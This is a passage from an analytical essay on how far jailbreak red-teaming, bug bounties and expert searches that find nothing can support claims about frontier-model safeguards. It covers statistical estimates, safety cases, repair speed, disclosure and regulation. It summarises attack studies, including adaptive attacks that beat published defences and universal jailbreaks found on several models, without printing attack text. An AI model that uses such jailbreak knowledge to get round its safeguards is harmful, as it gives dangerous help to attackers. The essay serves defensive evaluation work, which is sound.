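Someone with good reasons to trust the system can start with a stronger prior, but the test will then change their estimate very little. Suppose a developer's confidence in its design is equivalent to having already seen 10,000 clean hours. Before the bounty, it would put the system's chance of surviving another 10,000 hours at 50%. After 1,000 clean hours of testing, this rises only to 52%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the developer's trust in the design, so an outsider who doesn't share that trust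 has no reason to accept the figure.

This was the main argument of the 1993 paper. Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An engineer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours of perfect operation, about 114,000 years, to expect even odds of another billion without failure. Littlewood and Strigini showed that better statistics could not make up for the missing evidence. They discussed designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear industry guidelines, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Account monitoring and access limits can similarly reduce how much depends on a model's classifiers.

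### Why attackers are not random failures

Most of the differences between jailbreaks and ordinary software faults make testing less reassuring. Littlewood and Strigini's method requires tests that resemble real use. An engineer can approximate real use by sampling typical flights or telephone calls, but can't sample future attackers in the same way, because they choose inputs that nobody has tested.

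Rare faults are also much more dangerous when someone is looking for them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of operation. An airline could tolerate such a fault, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every day and teach others to do so, however rarely it would occur by chance.

The rate of discovery can also rise over time, even if the safeguards stay the same, because attackers share methods and get better software. T/(T + t) omits this, which makes it too optimistic. It also omits account closures and repairs, which slow real attackers down, and this omission makes it too pessimistic. These effects won't neatly cancel, and the 9% is best treated as a warning about extrapolation rather than a forecast for Fable 5.

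### Cost is a better question than existence

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* confirmed in February 2026 that the institute's red team had jailbroken every model it had tested, so the next system probably has a jailbreak too. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for this kind of inference. If something has happened in all of n trials, and we started with no idea how likely it was, the chance that it happens next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). UK AISI hasn't published how many systems' safeguards it tried to break, but if the number were 20, the chance for the next one would be 21/22, or about 95%.

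Suppose a 1,000-hour bounty finds nothing. At the middle exchange rate from the table above, it would miss a seven-hour jailbreak 24% of the time. Someone who began 95% sure that such a jailbreak existed should now be 82% sure. (The probability that one exists and was missed is 0.95 × 0.24 = 0.228, the probability that none exists is 0.05, and 0.228/0.278 is 82%.) The null result lowers the estimate, but the most likely explanation is still that the participants missed one.

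A null result is better evidence of how hard the jailbreak is to find. The same bounty makes it very unlikely that experts could find one in a few minutes. This is useful because a safeguard that takes an attacker several weeks to break deters many more people than one that takes an afternoon. FAR.AI treats its own null results this way, converting them into a minimum cost that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls "not a certificate of safety".

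Jailbreaks can be shared, so only the first person to find one has to put in the effort. The difficulty of finding jailbreaks is therefore most reassuring when the developer can also detect and fix them quickly.

### Estimating what the searchers missed

Participants usually find partial bypasses even when they find no universal jailbreak, and the pattern of these finds can help to estimate how much remains undiscovered.

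One approach comes from ecology. A biologist who catches 100 butterflies and has seen almost every species several times has probably found most of the common ones. If half the species have turned up only once, there are likely to be many more still to find. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as a catch.

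The main tool is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma codes during the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests, then:

Chance that the next test finds a new species ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a bounty produces 200 successful partial bypasses, which staff sort by method. If 30 methods appear exactly once, the chance that the next successful bypass uses a new method is about 30/200, or 15%. The chance that it is a universal jailbreak relying on an unseen method is therefore at most about 15%. Böhme uses the same reasoning in *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) to argue that, if testing has exposed no error, the estimated chance that the next test finds anything new is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error.

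In this example the limit is loose, because most new methods will not be universal. But if f₁ fell to two in the next 200 bypasses, it would suggest this group of attackers was running out of ideas, which would be a good reason to bring in a different group.

The estimate assumes that each find is a random draw from an unchanging pool, but bounty participants learn from experience and choose what to try next. If a programme pays only for new methods, people also have little reason to report duplicates, so nearly every method will appear only once and the search will look less complete than it is. Deciding when two attacks count as the same method is a judgement that can also change f₁ a great deal.

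A second approach compares two teams. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, another finds 10, and five appear on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the weaknesses, and it found 10, there must be about 40 in total. The teams found 25 different ones between them, so about 15 remain:

Estimated total = 20 × 10 / 5 = 40

Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many they catch again. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that every weakness is equally easy to find, and that the system doesn't change between the two searches.

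Some weaknesses are easier to find than others, which usually makes the estimate too low. If a system has 20 easy weaknesses and 80 hard ones, and each team finds half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, each team finds 14. On average they share about five, nearly all of them easy, and the formula estimates a total of about 38 instead of 100. The search looks more complete than it was because both teams found the same easy weaknesses.

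Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software written by separate teams. Even when the teams are independent, their programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For jailbreaks, this means two null results provide less than twice as much evidence as one. If two searches each have a 24% chance of missing a jailbreak, the chance that both miss it is about 6% if their failures are unrelated, but could be as high as 24% if they fail for the same reasons.

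Neither method works on universal jailbreaks when nobody has found any, since there is nothing to count. Both need counts of partial jailbreaks, sorted by attack technique and by the team that found them. Anthropic and OpenAI receive reports from bounties, governments and private firms, so they are better placed to compile these counts than anyone outside the companies. They could publish the counts without revealing how any of the attacks work.

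### What happened when the search got stronger

The calculations so far suggest that a stronger search should succeed where a weak one found nothing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

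The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. They could compare people with an automated search in 29 scenarios. The search used up to 800 queries per scenario and succeeded in 69% of them, while each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded.

Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. An organiser who had hired only the best of the three would have recorded a null result in about seven scenarios that somebody else could break. A null result can therefore depend heavily on who took part. The comparison doesn't show that people are generally better at this than the software, because the crowd had many more chances and the software made only one run per scenario.

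Small samples could also have been misleading. In one of the competition's challenges, which paired a defence with GPT-5 Mini, only about 0.2% of submissions succeeded. At that rate, 500 submissions would all fail 37% of the time.

These results are strong evidence against trusting short tests with fixed attacks, but weaker evidence against trusting a long bounty on a well-guarded model. Ten of the 12 defences mainly targeted prompt injection, and an attack needed to succeed only on the task being tested, not across a class of harmful requests. The original tests also mostly used collections of old attacks or automated searches that took little compute, rather than anything like 1,000 hours of paid human effort.

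In one closer case, outside experts broke the two-stage classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, although bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak that gave full detail. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's ready-made attacks after UK AISI's specialists had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, found none in its own search.

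Some null results still hold, including the one for Fable 5 under Anthropic's own definition. But specialists with good access have rarely spent weeks on a system and then reported finding nothing. Most public null results come from searchers who had less skill, access or time.

### What null results can distinguish

Even a heavily discounted search that finds nothing can help separate very weak safeguards from better ones. If each hour of the 1,000-hour bounty were worth only a thousandth of an expert-hour, and experts could break the system in ten minutes on average, the bounty would still miss the jailbreak only about 0.25% of the time. Such weaknesses do occur, since UK AISI broke one leading system in about ten minutes, and a long null result is good evidence that a system doesn't have one. It is much less useful for telling a system that takes experts seven hours to break from one that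 takes 70.

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were weak in this sense. When their automated search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Participants in the public bounty for Fable 5's safeguards made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. The tasks and standards of success were different, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of three orders of magnitude.

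FAR.AI's comparison is the clearest evidence, because Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on every model. Of the 500 combinations chosen by an expert, 231 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none were universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the 500 were probably variations on a few ideas. But even if they amounted to only ten independent attempts, a model as weak as Gemini would have resisted all ten about 0.2% of the time. The lack of universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflects a real difference in resistance to these attacks. The search also found universal jailbreaks on Gemini and Grok, which shows that it can find them when the safeguards are weak.

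Once models are strong enough to pass the same test, it can't show which is more robust. In FAR.AI's search, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, although Anthropic's automated attacker had far more success against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.

Counting lesser successes, such as the high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's bounties, can help to distinguish between strong systems. But participants found only one such vulnerability in the last of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time if that system had been no better than the first. Combining the three later systems gives stronger evidence. Participants found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those systems, against 13 in 695,000 queries to the first. Chance alone would produce a drop at least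 that large about 4% or 5% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed, but the most natural reading is that the safeguards improved.

Counting only universal jailbreaks would have shown much less. Participants found four at half detail in the first system. At that rate, they would have had about a 32% chance of finding none in the last system's 198,000 attempts.

Expert search times have a similar problem when each system has only one. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the rise from minutes to hours "a roughly 40-fold improvement". If two systems were equally hard to break and the chance of finding a jailbreak stayed constant throughout each search, one search would take at least 40 times as long as the other about one time in 20. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference,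 but the true ratio could be far from 40.

Pay makes a null result more informative, provided that capable people know about the bounty and are allowed to enter. A skilled attacker who values their time at $200 an hour and is sure of winning a $35,000 reward could justify spending up to 175 hours on it. If the reward stays unclaimed for a year, that suggests few such people expect to succeed much faster. But someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance of winning would stop at 17 or 18 hours, so an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence when success looks unlikely. Anthropic partly solves this problem by paying the private Fable 5 participants by the hour, so they earn money even if they find nothing.

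## What the evidence can assure about a deployed model

A developer that has finished its searches and released a model could claim that no universal jailbreak exists. It could also claim that finding one takes more than a stated amount of time or money. Or it could accept that people will find some, and claim that it will detect and fix them before they do much harm. These claims need different evidence, and most published search results are relevant only to the second.

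Testers can prove that a universal jailbreak exists by finding one, but no testing arrangement can show that none exists. A report that no tester has found one therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has none.

Several kinds of testing can support a claim about how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but each does so only for attackers like its own testers. UK AISI's times apply to experts with inside access. FAR.AI's prices apply to people who combine ready-made attacks, and a bounty's hours apply to outsiders who mostly work by hand. Internal teams can best estimate what a large automated search would require, because few others have the computing power to run one. A developer that claims a jailbreak would take weeks to find should therefore specify the kind of attacker it means.

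Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and costly enough that it can stop them before large-scale use. This is the third kind of claim, though the launch post doesn't say how slow, how costly or how soon. To support such a claim, a developer needs to know how quickly its monitoring detects a jailbreak, how long a repair takes and whether the repair holds. Anthropic's continuing bounty can help measure detection speed, since one of its purposes is to test the monitoring. Internal teams can time repairs, and government testers can attack the repaired version, as UK AISI tried to do with GPT-5.5.

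### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the simpler kind, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. Once a model can give such help, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk tolerable.

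In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of them at UK AISI, work through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The developer sets a threshold for expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year, and tries to show that the model with its safeguards stays below it.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents a realistic route to the harm. Each red-teamer then tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many they have managed after each hour of work. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1 by comparison with an unguarded model's. The result is a curve for each person, which the developer combines into an estimate of the extra time the safeguards would cost a real attacker. If an attacker makes Q useful requests a day and needs r of them, the work takes:

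- r/Q days with an unguarded model
- r/Q + E(r) days with a guarded one, where E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards

The next question is how many attackers would put up with the delay. Suppose ten novices start work on a weapon each year, half of those still trying give up every 30 days, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success.

| Help available | Days of work | Novices who finish | Expected successes a year |
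|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 30 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Guarded model, with 60 days of evasion | 90 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| No model | 120 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |

The unguarded model leads to 0.4375 more successes a year than would occur without it, and the guarded one leads to 0.0625 more, so the safeguards remove about 86% of the added risk in this example. If evading the safeguards took more than 90 days, a novice would do better to work without the model. Multiplying the added successes by the expected damage from each gives the expected added damage a year, which can be compared with the threshold.

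The estimate depends heavily on how long novices keep trying, which no red team can measure. If novices were more patient, and half of those remaining gave up every 90 days, the same safeguards would remove about 74% of the added risk. Clymer and colleagues would estimate the rate at which novices give up, like many other figures in the model, by surveying experts.

If a search finds nothing, the curve used in the calculation stays low for as long as the search lasted. The developer has to extrapolate beyond that point, which is risky for the reasons given in the previous section. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers to keep searching after release, including by watching social media and black markets for jailbreaks as real attackers would.

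They also suggest a way to include account bans without constantly interrupting the testers. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks. OpenAI switched off bans when UK AISI tested its biological safeguards. A second test of this kind would make those results easier to apply to ordinary users.

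### The assumptions that carry the argument

The attackers in this safety case are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, but some safeguards are now meant to stop well-resourced malicious actors. Anthropic gave concern about such actors as one reason for blocking so much biology on Fable 5. A safety case for that model would need a different red team and different estimates of attackers' patience.

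The red team must also be more skilled than the average attacker, have at least as many resources and want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues recommend that its members hold no equity in the developer. UK AISI's testers fit this description well. Internal teams have the skill, but employees who own shares gain from a successful launch. Bounty participants have the right incentive only while they think they can win.

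The test requests have to represent what attackers would ask for, which is harder to achieve for hacking than for a narrow area of biology because hacking offers so many routes to harm. The paper suggests testing tasks that should be especially easy to unlock, such as malware tasks close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

Finally, the developer must respond in time. In the example, it promises to bring the risk back down within a month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. But the attackers in their simulation needed weeks or months for each attempt. An AI agent that can break into a network in an afternoon would not give the developer that much time, and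 the researchers leave fast harms as an open problem.

The risk calculation is presented as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and some admittedly false assumptions, though a developer can choose cautious values. Writing out the argument is still useful because it lets critics challenge specific assumptions, which is much harder when a developer reports only "thousands of hours of red-teaming."

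The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* requires less mathematics. Developers should state what their safeguards must prevent and against which attackers, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then justify their conclusion that all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence and to review the justification, and would like developers to publish the justification, with redactions if needed. Under these principles, a null result is one item of evidence, and the developer must still explain why it is sufficient.

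### Detection and repair after release

A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose attackers find one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours and together spend 500 hours a week looking. They find one every two weeks on average. If each takes three days to fix, attackers have a working jailbreak for about 3 days in 14, or 21% of the time. Some of these periods overlap, which lowers the figure to 19%, or about a fifth. If finds occur at random, the formula is:

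Share of time = 1 − exp(−finds per day × days each one works)

The three days run from discovery, so this assumes that the developer hears about every jailbreak immediately. An attacker who doesn't report a jailbreak can use it for much longer.

| Situation | Finds per week | Days each one works | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 3 | 19% |
| Account bans halve the attackers' hours | 0.25 | 3 | 10% |
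| Repair takes one day | 0.5 | 1 | 7% |
| Finder keeps quiet; developer notices after 11 days | 0.5 | 14 | 63% |
| The same, but stored data help staff notice after four days | 0.5 | 7 | 39% |
| Bans halve the hours; one day to notice and one to repair | 0.25 | 2 | 7% |

Account bans reduce the number of jailbreaks found and also limit what someone can do with a finished one. The table doesn't include the second benefit. Bans work only if monitoring detects the attack and the attacker can't easily open another account.

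Stored data mainly help the developer notice a jailbreak sooner. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 also covers traffic through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic expects the data to help it recognise attacks spread over many requests. After someone reports a jailbreak, staff can also search the records for people who have already used it. This search doesn't stop the jailbreak from working any sooner, but the developer may learn who received dangerous help. The developer will usually have deleted records more than 30 days old.

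Quick reports from outsiders have the same effect as better monitoring, at much lower cost. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. Independent testing is useful because a developer's own test of a fix often covers only the jailbreak it already knows about.

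Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Confirmation can take time, especially if the company and the government disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic announced its new classifier for the Amazon technique 18 days after the export order, but that isn't a fair measure of how fast the company can work, because the model was offline and Anthropic was also negotiating with the government. A developer in a hurry will probably have to accept more false positives, as Anthropic did.

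A repair may also leave close variants of the jailbreak working, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6. In the starting case, the share would rise from 19% to 35% if attackers found one variant immediately after every repair and the developer took another three days to fix it.

The starting figures may also be optimistic. Five hundred hours a week is only about a dozen people working full time. At 5,000 hours a week, attackers would have a working jailbreak 88% of the time. A 1,000-hour search that finds nothing is also still consistent with a rate of one find per 333 hours. That rate would raise the original 19% to 47%.

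None of these percentages measures harm. A jailbreak that one person keeps private for a week counts the same as one that thousands of people share. Frequent repairs will hinder an attacker who needs months of help but may not affect one who needs a single afternoon.

### What weakens the assurance over time

Developers change their classifiers after the tests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic also says in its description of its cyber classifiers that they may change. After each change, the developer needs to search for new attacks as well as rerun old ones, since attackers will adapt to the changed classifiers.

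The same model may also be deployed with different safeguards for different users. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to let approved biologists use it without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model from the system around it, which includes the interface, the filters and the data the model can access. A test of one system is weak evidence about another that gives the same model new tools. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting whether safeguards are adequate for each major configuration instead of once per model.

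New attack methods, such as UK AISI's automated attacks, can make a system less secure even if it hasn't changed. Developers should therefore date their cost estimates and describe the tools the attackers had.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. This complicates the safety case because Clymer and colleagues compare the risk from a model with the risk if its developer had not released it. When rivals sell badly guarded models of similar ability, the second risk is already high, so the developer's own contribution looks small. That contribution could fall below the developer's threshold because competitors' safeguards got worse. A developer should therefore also publish the cost of jailbreaking its own model, which doesn't depend on what rivals do.

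### What a useful report would disclose

A reader needs seven facts to interpret a search for universal jailbreaks, and a developer can publish all of them without explaining how any attack works. Developers and testers have already disclosed each fact somewhere, but rarely all seven together.

| What to disclose | A good example | A gap |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | FAR.AI: more than three quarters of requests in a domain | Fable 5 launch post: no number |
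| Access | Fable 5 system card: bounty participants had no API access and couldn't rewind | Same card: unclear whether UK AISI saw classifier scores |
| Effort | Sharma and colleagues: estimated hours, with an interval and a method | GPT-6 Astra system card: no hours for the four private firms |
| Version tested | Fable 5 system card: the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 launch post: not mentioned beside the 1,000 hours |
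| Near misses | Cunningham and colleagues: count of attacks that passed more than five of eight questions | Fable 5: no success rate for UK AISI's single-question jailbreak |
| Payment | Anthropic's first bounty: $95,000 in total, nearly all for partial success | OpenAI's biology bounties: no word on whether anyone won |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic's bounty rules: public, including the need for consent | OpenAI's biology bounties: all findings confidential and no results published |

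Anthropic's bounty rules keep even fixed jailbreaks confidential. There is a case for this, since a fixed jailbreak can help attackers find the next one. But confidentiality also prevents participants from independently showing the public that a repair was too narrow.

System cards have wider problems of this kind. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more about comparisons with other models and about test questions leaking into training data.

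Simula also criticised the card for using a reassuring headline while giving little prominence to safety results that had worsened, including resistance to instructions hidden in material the model reads. Simula saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

According to Simula, Anthropic had also added a background measure that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without users being told. With any measure like this, a tester who gets a poor answer might conclude that the jailbreak had damaged the model's abilities, when a hidden safeguard was responsible.

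Reporting standards are more developed for tests of what a model can do than for tests of its safeguards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a standard called STREAM, which covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability but not red-teaming. GovAI wants a similar standard for safeguards, including how easily attackers can bypass them, how well the model performs once they are bypassed and how many harmless requests they block. It concedes that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release, both of which Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 depends on.

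### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. These developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

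The Act doesn't say how long anyone must search for jailbreaks, or what result is acceptable. The accompanying code of practice, which companies may choose to sign, is more specific. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking. They must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and must update the report if they have reason to think its argument no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could well trigger an update, but the public might never see the update.

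California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly as actual harm, stolen models and loss of control, so discovering a jailbreak would generally not count on its own.

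The California law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose testers had found a universal jailbreak would be taking a legal risk if it claimed that none existed. A true statement that omitted how weak the search was would be much harder to challenge.

The federal approach in the United States is formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. The export order against Fable 5, issued ten days after the executive order, showed how much pressure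 officials could apply without such a requirement. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell what the government tests or what would satisfy it.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish all seven facts in the table above.

### The argument over mandatory outside testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he favoured mandatory testing for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in November he proposed having government agencies, or organisations they license, do the testing. He also wants independent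 evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They could watch companies detect and fix problems in real time, which a short test before launch doesn't allow.

The best reason to mandate testing is that voluntary testing depends on the developers who are already most willing to do it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes Anthropic's early sharing of its first Mythos model as an ad hoc arrangement that succeeded because one company chose to act responsibly. It adds that officials improvised when they became worried about Fable. SecureBio tests models for developers, so it would probably benefit from a mandate, but the evidence supports one. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, and FAR.AI's comparison shows how much leading companies' safeguards can differ.

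A common rule could also protect developers from arbitrary decisions. After the export order, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process. It has a commercial interest in such regulation, because strict tests would hurt competitors with weaker safeguards and small companies that can't withstand the delay.

There are serious practical objections to a mandate. UK AISI already has more systems to examine than it can study for months at a time, and a mandate would add more. Rushed testers would produce null results that are weak evidence but carry official approval. A government that controls market access could also use a safety test for political or trade purposes, and whoever collects unfixed jailbreaks from every developer becomes an attractive target for spies. Licensed private testers would add capacity,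 but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

A badly written pass mark could make matters worse. Given UK AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks, a rule that no tester may find one would either keep most models off the market or reward developers for hiring poor testers. A more sensible rule would require a minimum amount of expert searching, published results, a demonstration of how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed, and new tests after major changes. It would still have to specify how much expert time is enough, which nobody has settled.

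Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in response to Amodei's June essay that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that controlling its deployment isn't enough. Jailbreak testing does little to address his concern that a model could escape its developer's control, since that could happen without a user getting past the model's safeguards.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep pace with development. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, when holding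 back products must have been expensive.

The pause suggests that Anthropic didn't think its existing filters were good enough for the models it expected to release next, but it doesn't show that the models already on sale were unsafe. The pause also partly matches Amodei's proposal that the law block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve too. But Anthropic decides for itself when its filters have improved enough, and its competitors can release their own models in the meantime.
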